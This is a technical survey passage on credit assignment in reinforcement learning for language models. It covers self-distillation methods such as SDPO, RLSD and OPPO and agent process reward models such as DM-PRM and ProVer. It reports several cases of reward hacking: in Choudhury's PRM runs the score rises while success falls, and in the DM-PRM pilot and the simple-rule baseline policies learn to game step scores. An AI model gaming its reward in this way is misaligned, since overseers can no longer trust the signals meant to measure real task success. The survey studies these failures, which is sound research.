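PRIME and IPVRM get their log ratios by training a second language model on verified outcomes. Several methods from 2026 skip that model and compare two sets of probabilities from the policy. Most of them show the policy the correct answer and check which tokens in its response become more likely. Bayes' rule gives a reason to think this comparison might measure credit.

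### The exact ratio

With a right-or-wrong reward, the odds of success from a prefix are $V/(1-V)$. Adding a token multiplies them by a ratio:

$$\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1-V(s_{t+1})} = \frac{V(s_t)}{1-V(s_t)}\cdot\frac{\Pr(y_t\mid s_t,\,R=1)}{\Pr(y_t\mid s_t,\,R=0)}$$

The ratio's numerator is how often the token comes next in continuations that succeed, and its denominator is how often it comes next in those that fail. For a fixed policy, the log of this ratio equals the change in the log-odds of success. Wang and colleagues use this form to motivate TPPO's value head.

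The 16 responses counted in the section on value heads confirm it. Eight succeed, and six of those start with the correct expansion. Eight fail, and two of those start with it. The ratio is $(6/8)/(2/8) = 3$, which raises the odds from 1 to 3 and the probability from 0.5 to 0.75. The full four-step example gives:

| Step | Success probability | Odds | Ratio | Log of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, correct expansion | 0.5 to 0.75 | 1 to 3 | 3 | +1.10 |
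| 2, sign error | 0.75 to 0.125 | 3 to 1/7 | 1/21 | −3.04 |
| 3, false check | 0.125 to 0.25 | 1/7 to 1/3 | 7/3 | +0.85 |
| 4, wrong answer | 0.25 to 0 | 1/3 to 0 | 0 | −∞ |

The exact ratio also measures a token's causal effect on success. The policy samples each token using only the prefix, so no hidden factor influences both the token and the outcome, and a token is more common among successes only if it raises the chance of success. But estimating the ratio directly would require sampling many continuations from every prefix.

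### Showing the policy the answer

A cheaper approximation puts helpful information $z$, such as the correct answer, into the prompt and rescores a response the policy has already written. The policy with this extra information is called the *self-teacher*. The log ratio for a token is

$$\log\lambda_t = \log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t, z) - \log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$$

and computing it takes one extra pass over the response. The self-teacher stands in for the successful continuations and the ordinary policy for the failed ones.

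Using the ordinary policy in the denominator changes the result even if the self-teacher matches the successful continuations exactly. In that case, $\lambda_t$ would equal $V(s_{t+1})/V(s_t)$. Step 1 would get a ratio of 1.5 instead of 3, and step 2 would get 1/6 instead of 1/21, so both ratios would be on the correct side of 1 but too close to it.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) uses the log ratio directly as the advantage. Its method, SDPO, doesn't need a reference answer. Instead, the self-teacher receives a successful response from the same group, an error message from the programming environment, or both. SDPO scores about 100 likely tokens at each position, not only the one the policy chose. The verifier's grade affects the update only by determining what the self-teacher receives.

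On science questions and tool use, SDPO averaged 70.2 percent and GRPO 66.6 percent. On the 131 programming problems in LiveCodeBench v6, SDPO reached 48.8 percent with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, compared with 41.2 percent for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many responses. Both methods were trained and evaluated on the same problems, with half of the tests held back from training.

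Finer credit explains only part of this gain. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's advantages over each response, giving every token the same value, SDPO still beat GRPO. The error messages and successful examples therefore help even without token-level credit. SDPO also depends on how well the model uses this feedback. It did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and mixing in GRPO's advantages helped the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly hurt stronger ones.

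### RLSD: the verifier sets the sign

SDPO can reward a token in a wrong response if the self-teacher favors it. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, let the verifier decide whether to reward or penalize a response and use the ratio only to adjust the amount. With $A$ as the response's GRPO advantage, their method, RLSD, is built on

$$\hat A_t = A\cdot\mathrm{clip}\big(\lambda_t^{\,\mathrm{sign}(A)},\,0.8,\,1.2\big)$$

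In a right response, tokens the self-teacher favors get more credit. In a wrong one, tokens it disfavors get more blame.

They trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that reads images as well as text, and averaged its accuracy over five benchmarks:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 51.5 |
| OPSD (copies the self-teacher, no outcome reward) | 52.5 |
| SDPO | 52.7 |
| GRPO | 53.9 |
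| RLSD | 56.2 |

RLSD's 2.3-point lead over GRPO is surprisingly large for such a small intervention. Yang and colleagues mix the ratio-adjusted advantage with the ordinary one, and the adjusted advantage's weight falls from one half to zero over the first 50 of 200 updates. The ratio can change a token's credit by at most 10 percent at the start, and the last 150 updates are plain GRPO. Repeated runs would show how much of the lead comes from the ratio.

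### OPPO: a running value without a value head

SDPO and RLSD treat each token's ratio separately. *OPPO* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) instead adds up the log ratios, as Bayes' rule suggests, to estimate the chance of success after each token.

1. The policy writes eight responses to a problem, and the verifier finds that $k$ are right. The starting value is $(k+1)/10$, which avoids estimates of exactly 0 or 1.
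2. The scoring model computes each token's probability with and without the correct answer in the prompt. OPPO limits each log ratio to between −3 and 3.
3. Starting from the log-odds $\ell$ of the starting value, OPPO adds one log ratio per token. A token's raw advantage is the resulting change in probability:

$$\ell_{t+1}=\ell_t+\log\lambda_t,\qquad A_t=\sigma(\ell_{t+1})-\sigma(\ell_t)\approx V_t(1-V_t)\log\lambda_t$$

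4. OPPO keeps the size of this advantage but takes its sign from the response's GRPO advantage, then normalizes across the group.

The factor $V_t(1-V_t)$ is 0.25 when success and failure are equally likely and about 0.02 when the chance of success is 2 percent. Once a response is almost certain to fail, its later tokens therefore get little credit, even if the self-teacher assigns them very different probabilities than the policy does.

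The error in the denominator carries over to the running value. Even if the self-teacher matched the successful continuations exactly, OPPO would estimate 0.6, 0.2 and 0.33 after the first three steps of the example, instead of the true values of 0.75, 0.125 and 0.25. For a response that ends correctly, the final estimate would be $1/(2-V_0)$, where $V_0$ is the starting value. On a problem the policy solves half the time, that is 0.67 instead of 1. Li and colleagues claim that a perfect scoring model would make the calculation exact, but this error would remain. They also report that on 200 responses the advantages added up to the outcome minus the starting value with an average error of 0.007. That is hard to reconcile with a final estimate of 0.67, unless clipping the ratios changed the sums considerably.

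Taking the sign of the credit from the verifier also discards information. Suppose a response contains the sign error but later corrects it and reaches the right answer. The error lowered the chance of success by 0.625, but OPPO gives it a credit of +0.625 before normalization. That is more than the +0.25 for the correct expansion. RLSD would give the error less credit than the expansion.

### OPPO's results

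The only computation OPPO adds is the extra scoring pass. In Self-OPPO the policy does the scoring, while in Teacher-OPPO a frozen 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model does. Li and colleagues trained two models on about 40,000 mathematics problems. The averages below cover seven benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming.

| Method | Qwen3-4B-Instruct, average | Qwen3-4B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | Phi-4-mini-instruct, average |
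|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 60.5 | 46.4 | 49.9 |
| SDPO | 61.9 | 48.2 | 51.1 |
| Self-OPPO | 63.2 | 49.5 | 52.6 |
| Teacher-OPPO | 64.3 | 51.3 | 54.0 |

Self-OPPO is the fairer comparison, since Teacher-OPPO uses knowledge from a much larger model. On average, Self-OPPO beat GRPO by 2.7 points with both models, and it beat SDPO by 1.3 points with one and 1.5 with the other. Li and colleagues did not run PPO, so the results don't show whether the running value is better than a trained value head.

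The AIME scores for Qwen3-4B need some caution because they differ widely between two tables. The main results give 46.4 for GRPO and 49.5 for Self-OPPO, but a table covering repeated attempts at each problem gives single-attempt scores of 26.7 and 31.7. Self-OPPO leads in both tables, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

Removing the running value from Self-OPPO lowered its AIME score from 49.5 to 46.8, close to GRPO's 46.4. Removing the verifier's sign lowered the score to 43.0. In the run without the sign, the training reward rose fastest at first, then declined after about 150 updates as the log ratios became extreme on text that merely correlated with the answer.

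### A model that knows the answer writes differently

The self-teacher's probabilities are conditioned on the answer, while the exact ratio depends on the policy's own successes. For example, a self-teacher given $x = 17$ may assign high probability to a shortcut that the policy could rarely complete without the answer. The shortcut then gets a high ratio even if the policy would be more likely to succeed with a slower method.

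Knowing the answer also changes a model's style. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model solve 100 problems with and without a full solution in the prompt. They counted uses of ten words that express doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". Including the solution reduced the average number of these words per response from 182.5 to 8.8, and the average response length from about 13,000 tokens to about 1,900.

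A policy that learns this confident style can stop checking its work. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses written with the solution in view, its AIME 2024 score fell from 54.8 to 20.2. Fine-tuning on 800 correct responses written without the solution lowered it only to 51.0. Training with SDPO on mathematics cut the score by about 40 percent, while GRPO raised it slightly. Kim and colleagues also ran GRPO with a penalty on the ten words, and accuracy fell, though by less than with SDPO, which suggests that suppressing doubt causes some of the damage.

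The variety of problems probably explains why these results differ from SDPO's gains on science questions. The chemistry set has only six main types of question, and the test questions come from the same types. When Kim and colleagues trained on up to 128 mathematics problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores with short responses. With 512 problems it fell behind GRPO, and on unfamiliar problems it did worse than the starting model even with the full training set.

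Information from the self-teacher's prompt can also leak into the policy's responses. Yang and colleagues found that a model trained with OPSD wrote "the reference solution says" about a solution it had never been shown. Such references became more frequent over 100 updates, while accuracy peaked within the first 20. They explain this by splitting the training loss into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPSD}} = \mathcal{L}^{*} + I(Y_t;\,Z\mid s_t)$$

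The first part, $\mathcal{L}^*$, measures how far the policy is from the average self-teacher over all possible reference solutions $Z$. The second, the mutual information, measures how much the self-teacher's next token depends on which solution it is given. Suppose one reference solution starts by expanding the brackets, another starts by moving a term, and the self-teacher is certain of the opening in whichever one it is given. The policy isn't given the solution, so its loss is lowest when it gives each opening a probability of one half. The loss then stays at $\ln 2$, and each update still pushes the policy towards whichever solution came up.

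Taking the sign from the verifier reduces this problem, and Yang and colleagues argue that it makes RLSD immune to leakage. But the self-teacher can still influence which words the policy learns to avoid. Suppose "wait" appears equally often in right and wrong responses, with advantages of +1 and −1, and the self-teacher gives it a much lower probability than the policy does. GRPO's updates would cancel. At full strength, RLSD gives the word +0.8 in right responses and −1.2 in wrong ones, for an average of −0.2. OPPO largely avoids this effect because it ignores whether the self-teacher gives a token a higher or lower probability than the policy does.

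*Tailoring Teaching to Aptitude* (2026) addresses the loss of doubt by training the policy away from the self-teacher, instead of toward it, at tokens where the policy is uncertain.

*VASPO* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the reference solution to both PPO's critic and a self-teacher. The critic still learns from the outcomes of responses the policy wrote without help, so it predicts the policy's own chance of success. Access to the solution improved the critic's predictions most near the end of a response. The self-teacher's ratio then changes the positive advantages by at most 20 percent.

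Across six mathematics benchmarks, VASPO beat PPO by 2.6 points with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and by 1.8 points with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo3 model. It also had a higher average than RLSD on both models, while OPSD lowered both models' scores. The comparison with PPO doesn't isolate the effect of the log ratios, because VASPO's critic also had access to the solution.

### FIPO: weighting tokens by later changes in the policy

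Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FIPO*, use a log ratio that involves no answer. Their method, from Alibaba's Qwen team, compares the policy's current probabilities with those it had when it wrote the batch. Each token's advantage is multiplied by a weight based on how the probabilities of that token and the following ones have changed:

$$f_t=\mathrm{clip}\left(\exp\sum_{k=t}^{T} M_k\,2^{-(k-t)/32}\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_k\mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_k\mid s_k)},\;1,\;1.2\right)$$

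A change 32 tokens later counts half as much as one at the token itself. The filter $M_k$ is 0 for tokens that have become more than 10 times as likely and 1 for all others. If every token in a long passage became 0.4 percent more likely, the weight would reach its limit of 1.2.

FIPO splits each batch into eight updates. At the first update, the two policies are identical, so every weight is 1. By later updates, training on other problems in the batch has changed the probabilities. A high weight therefore means that this training has made the rest of the response more likely, whether or not the response is right, so the weights do not estimate the chance of success. If the response is wrong, a high weight also increases the penalty.

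The filter is needed for stability. Without it, one run broke down around update 70. Update size jumped, and response length fell from around 1,400 tokens to below 800, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen team makes AI models think deeper with new algorithm*.

With the filter, FIPO raised the AIME 2024 score of Qwen2.5-32B to 56 percent, with a peak of 58, compared with 50 for DAPO. On AIME 2025, FIPO scored 43 percent and DAPO 38. FIPO's average response length grew to over 10,000 tokens, while DAPO's leveled off at about 4,000. FIPO also used twice as many problems per update as DAPO, for stability.

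Ma and colleagues describe these results as comparable to those of methods with value models, but they did not rerun those methods. FIPO scored 56, between the published scores of 48.8 for VC-PPO and 60 for VAPO. Ma and colleagues argue that the value models in those two methods start from models already fine-tuned on long reasoning, which may bring in outside knowledge. Running VAPO with a value model built only from the base model would test this.

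On a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, FIPO scored 40 percent on AIME 2024 and DAPO scored 36 percent, but on AIME 2025 they scored 19 and 18 percent. Responses stayed at around 1,200 tokens, so longer reasoning doesn't explain FIPO's gain in this experiment. FIPO also sampled 32 responses per problem, twice as many as DAPO.

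## Step credit for agents that act over many turns

An agent that shops on a website or searches a house works in turns. In each turn, the policy writes some reasoning and an action, such as a search or a click, and the environment returns an observation. Each turn is a natural step, so nobody has to decide where to divide a long solution, but other parts of credit assignment get harder.

Annotators can judge whether a step in mathematics is correct, but the correctness of an agent's action is less clear. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentPRM* that a web agent can undo a bad click with the back button. Going to a login page takes the agent away from the page it has to comment on, but it can't comment without logging in.

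The environment also adds luck. Write $a_t$ for the action in turn $t$ and $Q(s_t,a_t)$ for the chance of success after choosing it but before seeing the response. The change in the prefix value over a turn then has two parts:

$$V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)=\underbrace{Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)}_{\text{advantage of the action}}+\underbrace{V(s_{t+1})-Q(s_t,a_t)}_{\text{luck of the observation}}$$

Suppose a mug is equally likely to be in either of two cabinets, and the agent has time to open only one. The two choices are equally good, but the chance of success rises from 0.5 to 1 if the agent finds the mug and falls to 0 if it doesn't. This luck averages out over many attempts, but it makes the credit for a single turn noisy even with a perfect value estimate. Zhang also proves that when part of the environment is hidden, the text history, the action and the outcome may not determine even the sign of an action's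 credit.

Agents rarely succeed early in training. In the first update in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the policy attempted each task eight times. All eight attempts failed on 9 of the 16 household tasks and 14 of the 16 shopping tasks, so the outcomes gave GRPO no learning signal for those tasks.

### ALFWorld, WebShop and the PPO baseline

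Those tasks come from two benchmarks used in most of this research. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulated household, the agent might have to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet, usually within 50 turns. In WebShop, the simulated store from the later tests of PRIME, the agent usually has 15 turns to buy a product that matches an instruction.

Critic-based PPO looks weak on ALFWorld and WebShop with a small model. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) tested it with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and reported 54.4 percent success on ALFWorld and 51.5 percent on WebShop, figures that later papers copy. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) lists 80.4 and 68.7 percent for the 7-billion-parameter version of the model.

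Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even with the same base model. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* reports 78.2 percent for PPO on WebShop with the 7-billion-parameter model, almost 10 points above the commonly copied figure. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it reports 71.9 for RLOO, compared with the commonly copied 52.1. On ALFWorld, GRPO scored 66.3 in Fan and colleagues' runs and 75.8 in *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which treats copied PPO scores only as reference points. These gaps are as large as most of the gains below, so only comparisons within one paper are good evidence.

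*Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes a set-up in which PPO collects one attempt in each of 128 separate environments, while group-based methods make eight attempts at each of 16 tasks.

### Two trained PRMs called AgentPRM

Xi and colleagues train their PRM to predict the chance of success after each action, which they call *promise*, and the change in that chance from one action to the next, which they call *progress*. If $e_t$ is the PRM's error at step $t$, measured against the training label, the loss for that step is

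$$\tfrac12\,e_t^2+\beta\,(e_t-e_{t-1})^2$$

with $\beta = 1$, a weight unrelated to the scale of implicit rewards. The progress term costs nothing when the PRM is too high by 0.1 at two neighboring steps. It costs 0.04 when the PRM is too high by 0.1 at one step and too low by 0.1 at the next. This targets the weakness that sampled continuations exposed in PPO's value heads, which judged problems better than steps.

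The labels come from GAE on 16 complete attempts per task, so they need no extra continuations. Rollout labels took 1.9 times as many tokens on WebShop and produced a weaker PRM.

With Qwen2.5-3B, beam search guided by this PRM solved 76 percent of 100 WebShop tasks, compared with 57 percent for the same search with an outcome reward model and 46 percent for the fine-tuned policy alone. But these results concern choosing actions at test time. Xi and colleagues ran reinforcement learning only on two other games, where they used the PRM's score at the final step as the reward for the whole attempt, so these runs did not test step credit. The runs improved more steadily than with other reward models, but Xi and colleagues did not check whether the policy exploited the scores.

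*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) uses the same name for a different method, which does train a policy on step scores. The PRM learns to predict the average return of all attempts that took the same action from the same state. The policy then generates alternative actions, the PRM ranks them, and DPO trains the policy on the ranking. Because the PRM only compares actions from the same state, the method never sums its success estimates over an episode, which avoids the double counting described earlier.

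A fine-tuned Llama3.2-3B solved 64.9 percent of unfamiliar ALFWorld games, and three rounds of training raised this to 73.9, 85.8 and then 88.1 percent. Each round trained a new PRM on 10,000 attempts by the latest policy.

Choudhury also observed reward hacking. In one run, the success rate fell from 82 to 70 percent after 400 updates while the PRM's score kept rising. Scores from several PRMs trained on different parts of the data all rose too, so they did not reveal the hacking. Retraining the PRM between rounds reduced the problem, as it did for PRIME in mathematics.

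### Implicit rewards for whole turns

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* introduces iStar, a method that needs no step labels. After each batch, iStar uses DPO to train an implicit PRM on pairs of better and worse attempts at the same task. A turn's reward is the sum of the implicit rewards for all tokens the policy wrote in that turn, with the policy that generated the batch as the reference model. iStar normalizes these rewards over all turns in the group, then adds only the turn's own normalized reward to its advantage from the outcome.

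| Method | WebShop success, Qwen2.5-7B | WebShop success, Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 78.2 | |
| GRPO | 80.1 | |
| RLOO | 77.4 | 71.9 |
| PRIME | 81.5 | 74.2 |
| GiGPO | 84.1 | 72.7 |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5 | 80.5 |

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* introduces GiGPO, which finds states that several attempts at a task share and compares what happened after each action taken there. The scores at 7 billion parameters are averages of three runs, and the rest come from single runs. PPO scores about the same as GRPO here, although the paper does not mention pretraining the critic.

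In single runs with the larger model, crediting whole turns scored 89.1 and crediting tokens scored 82.0. Adding the step rewards to the outcome reward before computing advantages scored 81.3. The paper attributes the lower score for token credit to noise over long episodes.

The gain may also come from the choice of reference model. The reward pulls the policy towards the implicit PRM, as in the version of PRIME that used the latest policy as its reference. Here DPO has trained the PRM to prefer successful attempts, so the pull could help even if the log ratios don't identify the decisive turns. Training the policy directly with the DPO loss would help separate the two explanations.

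Since iStar needs only a ranking of attempts, it also works where no program can check the result. In SOTOPIA, a set of simulated social conversations, iStar raised Llama3.1-8B's goal score in hard scenarios from 7.92 to 8.06 out of 10 when the model talked to itself, and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. These are gains of about 2 and 7 percent, although the paper reports them as 14 and 48 percent.

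The paper has no dedicated test for reward hacking, but its training curves show no obvious sign of it. Step rewards and task success rose together, and episodes became shorter.

### DM-PRM: one yes-or-no question per step

A *decision model*, as *The Blindfolded Controller* (2026) defines it, is a pretrained model that chooses among given options and returns a probability for each. Fan and colleagues use a commercial one, Jev 1.13, as a PRM without training it. Their method, DM-PRM, sends the model the task and a log of the attempt, including whether it succeeded, and asks of every step whether it made progress. The probability of "yes", $p_{i,k}$ for step $k$ of attempt $i$, becomes an addition to the advantage:

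$$A_{i,k}=A^{\text{RL}}_{i,k}+w\,\frac{p_{i,k}-\mu}{\max(\sigma,\,0.1)}$$

Here $A^{\text{RL}}$ is the advantage from GRPO or another method, $w$ is a weight, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores over all attempts at the task. Even when every attempt fails, steps still receive different credit. The added term isn't potential-based, so it can change which policy is best.

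On WebShop, an untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so purchases scored 0.08 on average and searches 0.46. In a pilot run, the policy learned to browse, and purchases per 128 episodes fell from 39 to 23 within three updates. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing each step only with steps of the same kind, such as purchases with other purchases, and by reducing $w$ from 1 to 0.3.

All the results below use Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The PPO row is copied. Fan and colleagues ran the other methods themselves for 150 updates with the same number of attempts.

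| Method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.4 | | 51.5 |
| GRPO | 66.3 | 63.7 | 59.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.3 | 86.6 | 66.1 |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | 90.0 | 92.9 | 72.2 |
| GiGPO with DM-PRM | 91.3 | 93.5 | 69.6 |

DM-PRM's gain over GRPO is large and appeared in all three ALFWorld runs. Its lead over GiGPO is less certain, since the 95 percent interval for the difference excludes zero only in new rooms. About 91 percent of the WebShop test goals also occur in training. On goals that do not occur in training, DM-PRM scored 77.0 and GRPO 69.2, with one run each.

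DM-PRM also learned faster. It reached 80 percent validation success on ALFWorld after 70 updates, while GiGPO needed 120 and GRPO never reached that level. Scoring cost under $20 per run and took less than 2 percent of the training time. Episodes became shorter, so the runs finished sooner than GRPO's.

Agents trained with DM-PRM visit new places more often than those trained with GiGPO, which may slow them down. Within ten turns, GiGPO solved 62.9 percent of the tasks in familiar rooms, and GRPO with DM-PRM solved 53.4 percent. GiGPO favors speed because it discounts later rewards, whereas searching a new place explicitly counts as progress in DM-PRM's question.

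### How far one scorer carries across tasks

DM-PRM shows that a single frozen scorer can give useful credit in two quite different environments, ALFWorld and WebShop, without a PRM trained on step labels. However, much of the knowledge about each task comes from the question given to the scorer. The ALFWorld question lists what counts as progress, including opening an unsearched place and using the right appliance. For WebShop, Fan and colleagues chose among four wordings of the question using scripted episodes in which they knew which steps were right. They also added notes to the log when a click had no effect.

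Rewording the question lowered success in new rooms from 82.9 to 77.1 percent in single ALFWorld runs of 60 updates. The evidence comes from one small policy, and Fan and colleagues don't know what data the decision model was trained on, so it may already have seen these benchmarks.

A simple rule did not work as a substitute for the decision model. When Fan and colleagues gave full marks to any valid action that had an effect and wasn't a repeat, the policy learned to look around and check its inventory. After 60 updates, its validation success was 11.7 percent, compared with 32.0 percent for plain GRPO and 71.1 percent with the decision model.

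They also checked whether the policy learned to get high scores from the decision model without solving tasks. During the first 25 updates of an ALFWorld run, a failed attempt almost never had a higher average score than the median successful one. This test is limited because the decision model had access to the outcomes and the check stopped early. Stronger evidence is that success, which the environment measures independently, stayed high to the end of training.

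### ProVer: checking a judge's choice with fresh attempts

ProVer, the method in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), uses a language model to suggest where credit belongs but not to set the amount. It applies when one to three of eight attempts at a task succeed.

1. A judge, GPT-5.4-mini, compares the shortest successful attempt with the failed ones and picks up to four consecutive turns that may have made the difference.
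2. ProVer restores the environment to its state just before those turns, and the current policy finishes the task eight times from there. It does the same from the state just after them.
3. If the success rate is higher after the turns than before, ProVer adds the difference to the GRPO advantage of every token the policy wrote in them.

This is VinePPO's way of estimating values, applied at two points instead of at every step. The table gives success rates after 100 updates. The base models are newer and the test sets differ, so the scores aren't comparable with those above.

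| Method | Qwen3.5-2B, ALFWorld | Qwen3.5-2B, WebShop | Qwen3.5-4B, ALFWorld | Qwen3.5-4B, WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 84.1 | 42.5 | 93.8 | 45.7 |
| GRPO with as many attempts as ProVer | 84.1 | 39.0 | 93.3 | 44.9 |
| GiGPO | 85.8 | 44.6 | 97.0 | 40.9 |
| CriticSearch | 85.1 | 39.2 | 95.3 | 48.1 |
| ProVer | 90.8 | 47.7 | 98.3 | 47.9 |

CriticSearch uses the same judge model's verdicts on single actions directly as credit. ProVer beat CriticSearch in three of these four comparisons, and with both models on a third task, which involves answering questions by searching Wikipedia. Across all three tasks, ProVer beat GRPO by an average of 5.4 points with the smaller model and 4.3 with the larger. The averages come from three evaluation runs, so they may not reflect how much results vary between training runs.

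The judge's choice of turns matters. With randomly chosen turns, the larger model scored 94.0 on ALFWorld and 42.4 on WebShop, no better overall than GRPO. On the search task, the continuations showed a positive effect for 19.5 percent of the random choices and 62.5 percent of the judge's, so more than a third of the judge's choices failed the check.

Eight continuations provide only a rough check. If the chance of success is one half both before and after the turns, the estimated difference has a standard error of 0.25. Turns with no effect would then pass the check about 40 percent of the time and receive an average bonus of about 0.10. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that keeping only positive estimates introduces this bias. The bias is small compared with the GRPO advantage of a successful attempt in these groups, which is at least 0.625.

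With the larger model, ProVer generated 2.4 percent more tokens than GRPO on ALFWorld and 11.6 percent more on WebShop. The judge cost about $4 per run on ALFWorld and $11 on WebShop. The time per update rose from 3.39 to 3.73 minutes on ALFWorld and from 1.39 to 2.25 minutes on the search task.

Jung and colleagues did not test whether a policy can exploit ProVer. Persuasive text might influence which turns the judge picks, but the size of the bonus depends on what the environment returns. ProVer needs an environment that developers can restore exactly, which live websites rarely allow. It also can't help when every attempt in a group fails, because the judge then has no success to examine. DM-PRM does give credit in those groups, but nothing checks that credit against outcomes.
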